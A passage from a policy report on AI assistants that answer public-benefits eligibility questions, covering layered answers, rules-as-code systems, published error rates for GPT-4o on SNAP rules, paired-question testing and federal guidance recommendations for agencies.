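An assistant can also answer without waiting for the missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models recognize questions they can't settle, accepts a reply to an ambiguous question that covers each possibility. For the café worker, such a reply might read:

> It depends on your income and whether you have a meal plan. Paid work of at least 20 hours a week exempts you from the rule that bars most students. But you can't get SNAP if a meal plan provides most of your meals, or if your household earns more than your state allows. If neither rules you out, it's worth applying, since benefits for one person go up to $306 a month.

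This layout is about twice as long as the short answer and much shorter than the complete one. Details on asset limits, averaging hours and immigration status could go behind links labeled with the people they affect. An agency can get this layout by changing the assistant's standing instructions, which costs almost nothing. It should still test the change, since adding a warning about exceptions to Claude Opus 4.6's prompt led it to approve people who didn't qualify.

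Quoting the source can help readers check an answer. Few people follow links, so the quotation should appear in the reply. It should also include any exception, because an accurate quotation of the 20-hour rule alone could make an incomplete answer more convincing.

When the assistant can't find the rule, it should say so and hand the person over to someone who can resolve the question. Staff couldn't always do that when Code for America worked with New York State on live chat for WIC, a nutrition programme for women, infants and young children. A virtual assistant called Wanda answered basic questions and passed harder ones to state staff. But local agencies run the programme, and the state's staff couldn't see applicants' records, so they often had to refer people elsewhere. The partners eventually chose to improve Wanda instead of investing in live chat.

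### Letting a program apply the rule

Even with these changes, a model can still combine the rules incorrectly. Rules as code, an official version of a rule that software can execute, would move that step out of the model. The model would collect the facts through conversation, and an ordinary program would apply the rules to reach a decision.

Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, built such a system for 82 benefits and services in New York City:

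1. Before the conversation, a model reads the requirements for each benefit and writes a program that decides eligibility.
2. The software runs the program with an empty record of the person, and the program stops at the first fact it needs.
3. A model asks the person for that fact in everyday language and adds the reply to the record.
4. The software runs the program again, and repeats the cycle until the program reaches a verdict.

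The program shows only the questions needed to reach a verdict. For example, a SNAP applicant enrolled less than half-time would never have to read about work-study.

F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both false "yes" and false "no" answers. GPT-4o's F1 score was 35.7 when it reasoned in words and 55.6 with the programs, after nearly the same number of questions. Even the higher score is far too low for a public service, although GPT-4o is now an old model. The system sometimes asked for a child's age without checking that the household had a child. It also missed unusual cases, such as children who live with their parents but aren't claimed as dependents on anyone's tax return.

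The researchers took the test's requirements from the city's plain-English summaries, removed some uncertain wording such as "may be eligible", and wrote the answer key from the same text. If a summary left out a legal condition, both the program and the answer key would lack it, so the test wouldn't catch the omission.

### Errors in turning law into code

Models can still give incomplete answers when they work from official manuals. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, describes experiments with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model six states' manuals for SNAP, an American benefits program, and asked 19 questions about each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged about 4.4 for accuracy and 2.4 for completeness. In Michigan, 79% of the answers scored at least 4 for accuracy, but none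 did for completeness.

The two graders were not experts in the states' policies, and some questions asked for summaries of no more than 500 words. Still, the gap is wide and matches the suspected failure, because what the model stated was mostly right but it left a lot out. Some answers were wrong. One listed being aged 53 to 59 and already receiving SNAP among the criteria for getting SNAP in Georgia, apparently because the search had returned a passage about a work programme.

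GPT-4o did much better at filling in a template the researchers wrote, which had a field for each rule, such as the income limit for each household size. It got none of the income and asset limits right in the three states tested when it worked without the manuals, but filled in nearly every field correctly when it had them. However, people chose the fields, so if nobody had included one for meal plans, the resulting program would have no question about them.

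The researchers also had GPT-4o write a program to decide who must register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. They tried a simple prompt, a detailed one, and a sequence in which the model summarized the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the logic, and then turned the outline into code. The sequence lost some of the policy's provisions. The summary said people aged 51 to 59 had to register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under 6, which would wrongly impose the requirement on some people. The outline then exempted every carer without checking whom they cared for, which would wrongly excuse others. The resulting program didn't run. The detailed prompt worked best, but its program was only partly correct.

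Newer models write far better code, so these error rates are out of date. Legal review is still needed because a program repeats its mistake in every case it handles. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93% of the time.

Lawyers can inspect a program before anyone uses it, which they can't do with answers a model has yet to write. The engine from Simpson and colleagues makes this easier by linking each rule to the passage it came from. The main difficulty is translating the law into code and keeping it up to date. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes translating statutes by hand as demanding, although teams have begun doing it for French tax law. An agency could start with the few benefits that people ask about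 most.

A model would still have to explain the program's result, and it could drop a condition when it does. To prevent this, the program could output the conditions it relied on, and the software could display them unchanged below the explanation.

### Choosing a version of the assistant

An agency can recreate the problem with preference tuning without training a model, for example by trying 20 sets of instructions and keeping the one with the most thumbs-up ratings. It is safer to discard every version that fails a test of legal accuracy and then choose the one users rate highest from the rest.

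That test should include pairs of questions that differ in one fact. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) is a partial precedent. For each of 50 American benefits, it includes one question where the right answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". The pairs below go further by changing only the fact that triggers a condition or exception. Each question is about a full-time student who meets all the other SNAP rules.

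| Starting case | Changed fact | Correct verdict | Error if the assistant misses the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 25 hours a week for pay | A meal plan provides most meals | Yes becomes no | False "yes" |
| Exempt only through work-study | Is on a two-month break without work | Yes becomes no | False "yes" |
| Aged 49, works 15 hours a week | Is aged 50 | No becomes yes | False "no" |
| Aged 24, works 15 hours a week | Has approved work-study this term and expects to do it | No becomes yes | False "no" |

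Testers should count a pair as passed only if both answers are right. If an assistant misses the change in 20 of 100 pairs but gets everything else right, it answers 90% of the questions correctly and passes 80% of the pairs.

Each pair also needs a third version that leaves out the deciding fact. The assistant passes if it asks for the fact or gives a verdict that depends on it. With 200 such questions and a failure rate near 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

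Agencies should report false "yes" and false "no" rates separately. Using the earlier illustrative costs of $900 for a false "no" and $60 for a false "yes", an assistant that makes eight false "no" errors and two false "yes" errors causes $7,320 of harm. An assistant that makes two false "no" errors and eight false "yes" errors causes $2,280, although both made ten errors. For a benefit where overpayments lead to large debts, the second assistant could be the worse one.

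The agency should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the law changes. Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies that adopt AI without evaluating it are probably breaking the law, including the constitutional duty of due process. They cite the US tax authority's long-standing checks on its phone help line as proof that such evaluation is practical.

### Recommendations to agencies

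Blank and Osofsky carried out their study of automated guidance for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that answers that seem personal may lead people to rely on them too much. The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, an essay by Blank and Osofsky, describes several of the 20 recommendations that ACUS adopted. Agencies should:

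- explain the limits of their advice where the law is unclear or unsettled
- give access to the underlying statutes, regulations and decisions where practicable
- let people keep a dated and timed record of the conversation
- consider when relying on the guidance in good faith should protect someone from penalties

If an assistant wrongly told someone not to report a pay rise, the last recommendation would help them avoid a penalty, but they might still have to repay the benefit. It would not help a student who never applied because an assistant wrongly said they were ineligible. To help that student, Congress would have to let agencies backdate claims when a saved conversation shows that official advice caused the delay.

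ACUS adopted these recommendations before agencies had generative chatbots, so they need some updating. Blank and Osofsky found that no federal agency published an archive of changes to its automated guidance. Old versions of the scripts would be enough for scripted tools like Emma, but for a generative assistant the agency would also have to record the model version, the standing instructions and the passages retrieved for each answer. Those records would help investigators find out whether an exception was lost in the source, the search or the model.

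### Would people still apply?

Longer answers full of conditions might discourage eligible people, as the longer worksheet did in the tax-credit experiment. But people using a program that asks one relevant question at a time don't have to read most of the conditions, and the layered answer above includes only those likely to matter to a student with a job.

Both designs have risks. People can abandon a conversation after the third question, and a layered reply can hide the warning someone needs, as Emma's travel answer shows. People may also want something other than information. Nearly half of those who used Wanda thought they were starting an application. Ending the reply with a link to a form already filled in with the facts the person has given might increase claims more than cutting another sentence about eligibility would.

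No published trial appears to have compared short, layered and complete answers by how many eligible people apply. An agency with a busy assistant could run one by assigning the three types of answer at random and checking who applied and who qualified. To reliably detect a difference such as 19% versus 23%, as in the sketch of cautious answers, it would need about 1,600 eligible people for each type. It should also follow up people who never applied, at least by survey.
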